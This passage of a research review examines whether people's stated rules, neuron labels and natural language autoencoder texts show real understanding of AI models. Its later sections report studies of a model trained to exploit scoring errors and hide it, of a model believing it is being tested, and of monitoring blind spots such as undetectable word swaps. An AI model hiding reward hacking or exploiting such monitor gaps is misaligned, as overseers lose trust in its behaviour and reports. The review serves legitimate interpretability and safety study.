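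Of the accurate predictors, 52% described the rule correctly, compared with 7% of the others. Someone picked at random from this group has a 45% chance of being an accurate predictor (odds of 23 to 28). That chance rises to 86% (12 to 2) if the person described the rule correctly and falls to 30% (11 to 26) if they gave a wrong description or none. A correct description was therefore good evidence that a person could predict the AI, but a wrong or missing one was weak evidence that they couldn't, because it only cut the odds by about half.

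The numbers are small enough that if two more of the poor predictors had stated the rule, correct descriptions would have been less than four times as common among accurate predictors as among poor ones. Luck does not explain how nine people predicted well while describing the wrong pattern. Someone guessing on every test case would get 16 or more right about six times in a thousand, so we would expect fewer than one such score even if all 51 people had guessed.

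When the highlighting covered 85% of the bump, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but only 8 of them predicted accurately. Baer and colleagues suggest that the coding may sometimes have been too lenient, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. People may also have known the rule but applied it to the wrong part of the line because the highlighting was slightly off, in which case their prediction scores would understate what they knew.

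### What the nine people may have done

Baer and colleagues did not work out which rule each person had used, so we can't conclude that the nine people misreported their own rule. Some of them may have found a different rule that worked. A peak begins with a rise and a valley with a fall, so someone who answered A whenever the line rose at the start of the highlighted stretch would often be right. If this person wrote "A has an upward trend", the coders would probably have marked it wrong, even though it accurately described what the person did. Items on which the two rules give different answers, such as a line that dips before a highlighted peak, could have shown which rule a person was using.

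Others may have learned the AI's rule but been unable to put it into words. Baer and colleagues consider this plausible because few people are used to describing abstract curves, and the participants had only a few sentences to do it.

Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, not how participants had made their own predictions, so someone who knew they had relied on a shortcut could have left it out and given their best theory of the AI instead. Edmunds and colleagues avoided this problem by asking students for instructions that would reproduce the students' own answers. Baer and colleagues also asked how people's approach had changed during training, but most people replied that they had used trial and error, had not changed their approach or had not found a pattern.

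### Feeling that one understands the AI

Participants also rated statements about the explanations, including one about whether they understood how the AI worked. In the group with fully correct highlighting, about 30 of the 51 people (59%) agreed that they understood, 23 predicted the AI accurately, and 14 stated its rule.

The gap was wider when the highlighting was poor. At 70% overlap, 40% of people still said they understood the AI, and at 55% overlap, 37% did. On average, these groups had predicted barely better than chance throughout training, even though they learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

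People who gave a high rating on one statement tended to do so on all five, with correlations of .65 to .83 between the ratings. The ratings were only weakly correlated with accuracy, at most .24 when averaged over the four groups. These correlations were .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct highlighting and mostly near zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues then split the group with fully correct highlighting and found that the ratings were slightly correlated with accuracy among the 23 accurate predictors and not at all among the other 28. This comparison is hard to interpret because the subgroups are small and people within each had more similar scores, which tends to weaken any correlation.

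### Michie's demand that machines teach

Some researchers had long wanted to measure how well people understand a machine by testing how well those people perform. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, trace the idea to Donald Michie, a machine learning pioneer who proposed three criteria for learning systems in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach this to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the data.

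The benefit of an explanation can be written as a difference between two groups of people:

benefit = accuracy after studying the machine's explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

A negative result means the explanation did harm. Muggleton and colleagues compare their measure to a school comprehension test, in which a child answers questions about a passage. A person can pass without stating the rule, just as the child can pass without summarizing the passage.

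In one experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students short logic programs that defined family relationships. One program defined a relation *p* that holds between X and Y if X is a parent of a parent of Y, which makes X a grandparent of Y. Some students saw the programs with meaningless codes in place of "father" and "mother". The students answered seven questions about who stood in the relation to whom and also had to give the relation a meaningful name, so we can compare how well they applied it with whether they could name it. The table shows their average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

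| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

For every relation, students who named it correctly did better, but those who named it wrongly still got most of the questions right for the first three. Many wrong names were close, such as "grandfather" for "grandparent". The program also stayed on the screen, so a student could trace it step by step from one person to the next without realizing what the relation was. Tracing the program was harder for "ancestor", because the definition refers to itself, and students who misnamed that relation did little better than chance.

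These students probably used the rule in front of them when they answered correctly, so their results show that a person can follow a rule and misname it. The nine people in the experiment by Baer and colleagues may have done the same, but they had to discover the rule themselves.

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in invented chemistry. People could not learn the relation from examples, but they could apply the definition that a learning program had produced. The program thus met Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

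### Written strategies in a board game

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked people for fuller descriptions. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming territories and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Some people studied explanations based on these rules, while others saw only which moves were right. Everyone then chose moves in 15 new positions, and 43 people then described their strategy for six of their moves.

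The rule for winning in two moves is to create two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of the three things a player needs, with the third still free, so the opponent can block only one of the two. The researchers scored each description on five levels:

- **Level 0:** the answer contains nothing relevant.
- **Level 1:** it correctly mentions at least one element of the program's rule, such as getting a pair.
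- **Level 2:** it mentions all the elements.
- **Level 3:** it gives them unambiguously and in the right order.
- **Level 4:** it also explains why the move works, for example that the opponent can block only one pair.

They counted levels 3 and 4 as high quality. Adding up their four groups gives these totals:

| Moves needed to win | High-quality answers | Right move | Other answers | Right move |
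|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32 | 31 | 38 | 12 |
| Two | 13 | 11 | 89 | 44 |
| Three | 0 | – | 86 | 49 |

People who described a move well had nearly always chosen the right one. Part of this link comes from the method. People were explaining a particular move, so someone who had missed a win could not truthfully say that the move created two pairs and left the opponent with none. The researchers also preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves, so the table doesn't show how often people chose correctly in general.

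For the hardest positions, 49 of the 86 moves were right, but nobody gave a high-quality answer. To state the program's full rule, a player would have to describe making one pair, letting the opponent block it, and then making two pairs. A player could choose a good first move with only part of this plan in mind, or by luck, since more than one move may lead to a win. Answers that mentioned more elements of the rule tended to go with better moves.

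The evidence that explanations improved people's descriptions is weak. In the two-move positions, students who had studied the explanations gave 9 high-quality answers out of 23, compared with 1 out of 9 for students who had not, but one group had only nine students and the other had four. Among the 30 people recruited online, the counts were 2 of 37 and 1 of 33.

The moves people made are better evidence of whether the program could teach. In a sample of 58 people recruited online, those who studied the explanations did better than the others in two-move positions but got worse in three-move positions. Ai and colleagues think that people could take in only part of the longer rule and made mistakes when they applied it. The program therefore met Michie's criterion with the shorter rule but not with the longer one.

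The researchers assumed that people can state the rules they apply, which studies of category learning have called into question. A low-scoring answer could mean that the player had no plan, had a different plan or could not describe the one they had. Ai and colleagues also tried to infer a player's rule from a move. When one player overlooked an immediate win on one island, the software inferred a rule about stopping the opponent from taking another. Many rules can explain a single move, so this demonstrated the method more than it measured the player's rule.

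A later experiment recorded much more of what people did. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) had people sort fruits by weight using a balance that compared two at a time. The researchers matched each person's sequence of comparisons with known sorting methods to estimate which rule the person used. They also asked people which sorting methods they knew from a list that included two made-up ones, but relied on the comparisons to identify strategies. They did not ask people to describe how they sorted, which would have let them check the descriptions against the comparisons.

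### Explanations written by language models

Researchers wrote the templates for the Island Game explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether language models could take over this work. Their participants learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the suspects as evenly as it can. If a test separates them into shares *p* and 1 − *p*, its expected information in bits is:

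*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it provided, scaled so that the best available test always received the maximum score.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. The three groups did not differ reliably on circuits or on two related problems, one about blocked water pipes and one about finding a number in an ordered list. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the models' did not. That result is tentative because the researchers chose this subgroup after the main comparison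 showed no reliable difference.

Three language models, two of which had also written some of the explanations, had rated the model-written explanations above the handmade templates from earlier studies. Their ratings also did not reliably reflect whether an explanation was correct. The three models gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation describing a method that fails on many circuits. The researchers themselves checked the explanations before the experiment and caught such errors. The study used models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and newer models may write explanations that teach better.

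The experiment collected no verbal reports. People picked a test from a list or answered "I don't know", so their scores cannot show whether they could have stated the principle of splitting the suspects evenly. In a circuit with its parts in a single line, someone who always tested the middle would make the same choices as someone who understood the principle. Asking both how they chose might have revealed the difference.

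### Putting an AI's concept into words

Some explanation methods show people a set of similar image fragments that represent what an AI has detected in a picture. People have to work out for themselves what the fragments have in common. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Romy Müller tested how people label such sets. Thirty-three people looked at 60 railway scenes that a simulated AI had classified as dangerous or not. Each scene came with five fragments of other pictures, supposedly showing what the AI had seen, and people named the concept in a word or short phrase. Müller had assembled the sets by hand and so knew what the fragments in each one shared.

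In some sets, everyone had the same relation to the tracks, such as walking on them. About 94% of the labels for sets that closely matched the scene mentioned this relation. In other sets, the fragments shared only a surface feature, such as red clothing or an umbrella. Only 42% of the labels for these sets mentioned a surface feature, and some people just wrote "person" or "man".

People had the fragments in front of them, so forgetting cannot explain the missing features. They may have ignored clothing because they were looking for something relevant to danger. This would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain a judgment by what they think ought to influence it, though here the judgment was an AI's. Alternatively, people may have noticed the clothing but thought it not worth writing down.

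People rated how well the AI had done its job at an average of 32 out of 100 when the fragments shared only a surface feature, and 63 when the fragments closely matched the scene. Many people could apparently tell that something was wrong with the AI's concept, even when they did not identify the concept in their label.

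## Using a stated rule as a test of interpretability

An AI system is interpretable to the extent that people can understand how it reaches its outputs. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, nine people predicted the AI's outputs well but described the wrong pattern. They understood the system if being able to predict its outputs is enough, but not if understanding requires stating its rule.

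Researchers testing whether a person understands a model could require the person to state its rule, and count anyone who can't as not having understood it. They could treat a stated rule as sufficient and test no further. Or they could count it as one piece of evidence, alongside the person's predictions.

### Necessary, sufficient or one piece of evidence

A good reason to require a stated rule is that other people can use it. Suppose a bank clerk has watched an AI decide thousands of loan applications and can now predict its refusals, but can't explain how. A rejected customer has no rule to challenge, and a new clerk would have to watch thousands of decisions too. If the clerk could say "It refuses anyone who has moved twice in a year," a lawyer could challenge the rule, a colleague could learn it in a minute, and anybody could work out how the AI would treat an applicant unlike all the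 earlier ones.

Some rules are hard to put into words, such as Ashby and Crossley's rule for striped patches, which compares the stripes' tilt with their width. If an AI used this rule, a person could predict nearly all of its answers and still fail a test that requires stating the rule. The same person might pass after an algebra lesson without learning anything more about the AI.

A correctly stated rule could be accepted as enough to show that a system is interpretable, because people rarely guess the correct rule by luck and the rule covers every case, including those nobody tested. When Baer and colleagues gave people fully correct highlighting, nearly everyone who stated the AI's rule also predicted well what the AI would do. But people can know a rule and be unable to apply it, as may have happened with Rosedahl and colleagues' instruction "more thick than tilted". A person might also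 repeat a sentence from the system's manual without understanding it.

A stated rule can change a researcher's confidence that someone understands an AI without settling the matter, but some correct statements provide almost no evidence. For example, most people asked how a bank's AI judges applicants would mention income before seeing any of its decisions. If they still mention income after studying the AI, and the AI does use it, the researcher can't tell from their answer whether the studying helped. To find out how much evidence a statement provides, the researcher has to ask the same question of people who have never seen the AI.

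### Understanding as a set of abilities

The disagreement about statements reflects two views of understanding. On one view, understanding a model means being able to do certain things with it, such as predicting its outputs or noticing when it will fail. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines comprehensibility in this way, following Muggleton and colleagues. One model is more comprehensible than another if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new, randomly chosen cases.

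On the other view, understanding requires knowledge that a person can put into words and defend. A native speaker of English can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but may be unable to explain the difference to a foreign student. A grammarian can explain it and can also recognize when a textbook's rule is wrong. In this sense, only the grammarian understands English grammar.

The two views conflict only if understanding is a single ability. Stating a rule is also an ability, and which abilities matter depends on the job. A nurse who works with an alarm system needs to predict when it will be wrong, while an inspector deciding whether the system is lawful needs a rule to compare with the law.

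The definition of comprehensibility also has a weakness that a stated rule can help expose. Suppose a model sorts squares by brightness, and only one square in a hundred is large and light or small and dark. A person who believes that the model sorts by size will mispredict its answer on 1% of randomly chosen squares, and so appear to understand the model almost perfectly. If this person says "It goes by size," the researcher learns of the error.

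Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a rule's comprehensibility from its plausibility, meaning how willing people are to accept it as an explanation. Anyone could apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but nobody would believe it. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people and found no preference for short rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some subjects. A rule may therefore be more convincing without being easier to use.

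### Weighing a statement against predictions

Suppose a learner studies how an AI sorts squares, using examples in which every large square is dark and every small one is light. When the researcher asks for the AI's rule, the learner says "brightness". The learner then predicts, without feedback, how the AI will sort six large light squares and six small dark ones. On these conflict items, where size and brightness point to different answers, 10 of the 12 predictions follow size.

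To work out how strongly this favors size, the researcher needs to assume how often people slip, meaning that they press a button their own rule doesn't call for. With a slip rate of 10%, a learner who used size must have followed the rule ten times and slipped twice. A learner who used brightness must have slipped ten times and followed the rule twice. The odds in favor of size are:

(0.9¹⁰ × 0.1²) / (0.1¹⁰ × 0.9²) = 9⁸ = 43,046,721

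So the predictions are about 43 million times as probable if the learner used size. This figure assumes that the learner used one of these two rules throughout, that each slip was independent of the others, and that the slip rate really was 10%. The odds are far lower for other assumptions:

| Alternative to size | Odds in favor of size |
|---|---|
| Brightness, with 10% slips | 43 million to one |
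| Brightness, with 25% slips for either rule | 6,561 to one |
| "Large or dark", with 10% slips | As low as 81 to one |
| Guessing on every item | 14 to one |

The "large or dark" rule fits best if both exceptions were small dark squares that the learner put in A, because they also belong in A under that rule. If the exceptions were the last two items, the learner may instead have switched from size to brightness at that point. The twelve predictions are 81 times as probable under this account as under size with two slips, but a researcher who chose the moment of the switch after seeing the answers should give that figure less weight. If the researcher asked for the rule after the test, "brightness" could be an accurate report of the rule the learner had just adopted.

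The learner's stated rule is also evidence. If nine out of ten people name the feature they use, an answer of "brightness" favors brightness by nine to one, as much as a single conflict item does. Combined with the twelve predictions, it lowers the odds for size from 43 million to one to about 4.8 million to one, which doesn't change the conclusion. If the researcher had tested only one square and the learner had followed size, the statement and the prediction would cancel out. A statement therefore matters most when conflict items are few or hard to obtain.

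The learner's statement may still be correct about the AI's rule, even if it is wrong about the learner's own. If the AI does sort by brightness, the learner has stated the AI's rule correctly but mispredicted 10 of the 12 squares. A second person who followed the statement, as the yoked partners did with letter strings, could get all 12 right, so the statement is worth passing on even though the learner doesn't use it. A researcher would need both the statement and the predictions to see that the learner had described the AI usefully without understanding it.

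### Labels for the parts of a model

Researchers also label the parts inside an AI model, and another AI model now usually writes the labels. A language model contains many units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every word or piece of a word the model reads. A label such as "days of the week" is in effect a stated rule for when the neuron is active, so researchers can check the rule against the neuron's activations.

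*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score such labels. As The Decoder describes it in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 first looked at texts together with a neuron's activations and wrote a label. It then used the label to simulate how active the neuron would be on each word, and the score measured how well the simulated activations matched the real ones. This resembles giving a learner's instructions to a partner, except that GPT-4 played both roles.

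In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported scores for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 reached at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring label might describe only a correlation, and that some neurons might respond to concepts for which people have no words. A neuron that is active on periods could be preparing the model to capitalize the next word, or counting sentences. The label "periods" would predict its activations equally well either way.

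Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences to fit each label and searched for texts that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their labels, and only half of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its label.

Their paper gives an example of how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Only a conflict item, here an excerpt containing "2001", could reveal the error. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones does.

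Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons to represent the concepts in their labels. They gave the model a task that depended on a concept, such as naming the year after a given year, and replaced the neuron's activation with the one it had for a different input. If the model used the neuron to represent the year, its answer should have changed to match the year in the other input. They found little or no such effect. A label can correctly describe when a neuron is active without identifying anything the model uses to produce its answer.

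In more recent work, researchers mostly label features found by a sparse autoencoder, an added network that splits a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Scoring these labels has run into similar problems. Heap (2026) reports in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that labels for networks with random weights score about as well as labels for trained ones, although a random network has learned nothing.

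*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a simple rule could pass one common test without using the label. In this test, a language model reads a label and a text with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the label. The software that built the test marked about 3.6 words per text where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks reached an accuracy of .969, compared with .838 for the language models and .5 for guessing. This rule had an advantage because it used the number of marks in the inactive texts, but a version without this information still reached .905 on GPT-2.

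The result means that a score of .838 alone is no evidence that a label is good. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the label, which serves the same purpose as questioning people who have never seen the AI. Chen did not find that the language models used the shortcut, or that published rankings of features were wrong.

### Turning activations into text and back

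In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a method that generates paragraphs describing what a model is representing at a given moment. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the model's activations at one layer and one word, as a long list of numbers, and turns them into text. The reconstructor then predicts the numbers from that text alone.

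Training rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean activation every time scores 0. Both copies were first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text the model was processing, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without this initial training, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the score kept rising, so the reconstructor can evidently recover activations from text that is meaningless to a human reader.

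Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing a model's activation well from a text shows only that the text identifies the model's state, not that it describes the state truly. They imagine a text that links the state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the claim about bad news with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

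Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves mathematically that no score based on reconstruction can detect when the verbalizer swaps words and the reconstructor swaps them back. For example, if the verbalizer writes "mouse" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "mouse", every reconstruction stays exactly as good, but a human reader gets the animals wrong.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained one autoencoder on deliberately bad guesses. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal ones did, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders released by Anthropic. More than three-quarters of the claims in the autoencoders' texts were either unsupported or contradicted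 by what the model had been reading. For a passage about a performer's real name, one autoencoder's text had the right topic but gave several different made-up names.

The same texts were still very informative. A language model that saw only the text could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time. This is the case Šekrst and Geld describe, where a text identifies the right state even though much of what it asserts is wrong. But Lek and colleagues compared the claims with the passage, so a claim that the passage doesn't support could still be true of the model's internal state.

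### How the developers check the texts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the texts to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other methods, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. They warn that individual claims in the texts are often false, and advise reading for themes, especially those that recur over several words.

In one such case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, even at points where nothing in the message suggested it. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

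In another case, the model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit words in the text to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affected the model, but the evidence for this is the new rhyme, not the reconstruction score.

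Šekrst and Geld also object that such checks are missing where people most need them. The team wanted to know whether Claude sometimes believes it is being tested without saying so. Nobody can observe this belief directly, so the team varied things that should affect it, such as how realistic the prompts were. The texts then mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. Šekrst and Geld think this shows that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state might be a belief about being tested or might only reflect that a prompt looks artificial.

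Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting the answer, as Edmunds and colleagues did when they simulated learners with known rules. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator with access to the texts could discover the hidden motive without seeing the training data. This success is evidence for the method, but a motive that arises without being planted may be harder to find.

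Denamganaï's results were less encouraging in a test where the cause of the answer was known. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Denamganaï ran each model again without the hint to determine whether the hint had caused the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson varied one detail of a situation. A simple statistical classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the texts the autoencoders produced never mentioned it.

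Denamganaï also asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. Its scores were scaled so that 0% is the score with unrelated evidence and 100% is perfect. The model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the autoencoders' texts, compared with at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. The autoencoders for Claude may do better, since Qwen and Gemma are far smaller models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims in the texts by using activations from several layers and words, among other changes. They also found that long training can make the texts worse for some kinds of audit.

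Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using the texts as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of the claims about what a state does by changing the state and watching the model's behavior. They should report these claims separately from words that only identify the state. They should also check more when a mistake would be more serious, and assume that the other claims are wrong at least as often as the checkable ones. The first condition is the most useful because it uses a conflict item again, since a true and a false description of a state should predict different behavior once someone changes the state.

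### Models that report their own weights

A researcher can also ask a model directly how it decides. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 imagined people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person had random weights for five features, and the models saw only examples of choices, not the weights. The team then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, using separate sessions so that the earlier choices were not visible. The answers correlated with the weights fitted to the models' choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense does not explain the result. After the models were also trained to report the weights for some of the imagined people, the correlations for the others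 rose to .74 and .75, close to the .80 found for people choosing homes.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models to choose by certain weights may also have taught them to report those weights without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may draw on stored facts about the model, not on monitoring of a decision as it happens. In the same way, a vegetarian can explain a restaurant order by knowing that they don't eat meat, without having observed the choice. Singh and colleagues would accept a report as introspection only if it depended on internal states that the input does not reveal, and if the model produced it from a representation of those states. Accurate answers alone can't establish the second condition. A stored fact is useful to someone who only wants to know the weights, as long as it is true,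 but it could go out of date. A researcher could test this by training a model on new choices that reverse some of its weights and checking whether its reports change along with its decisions.
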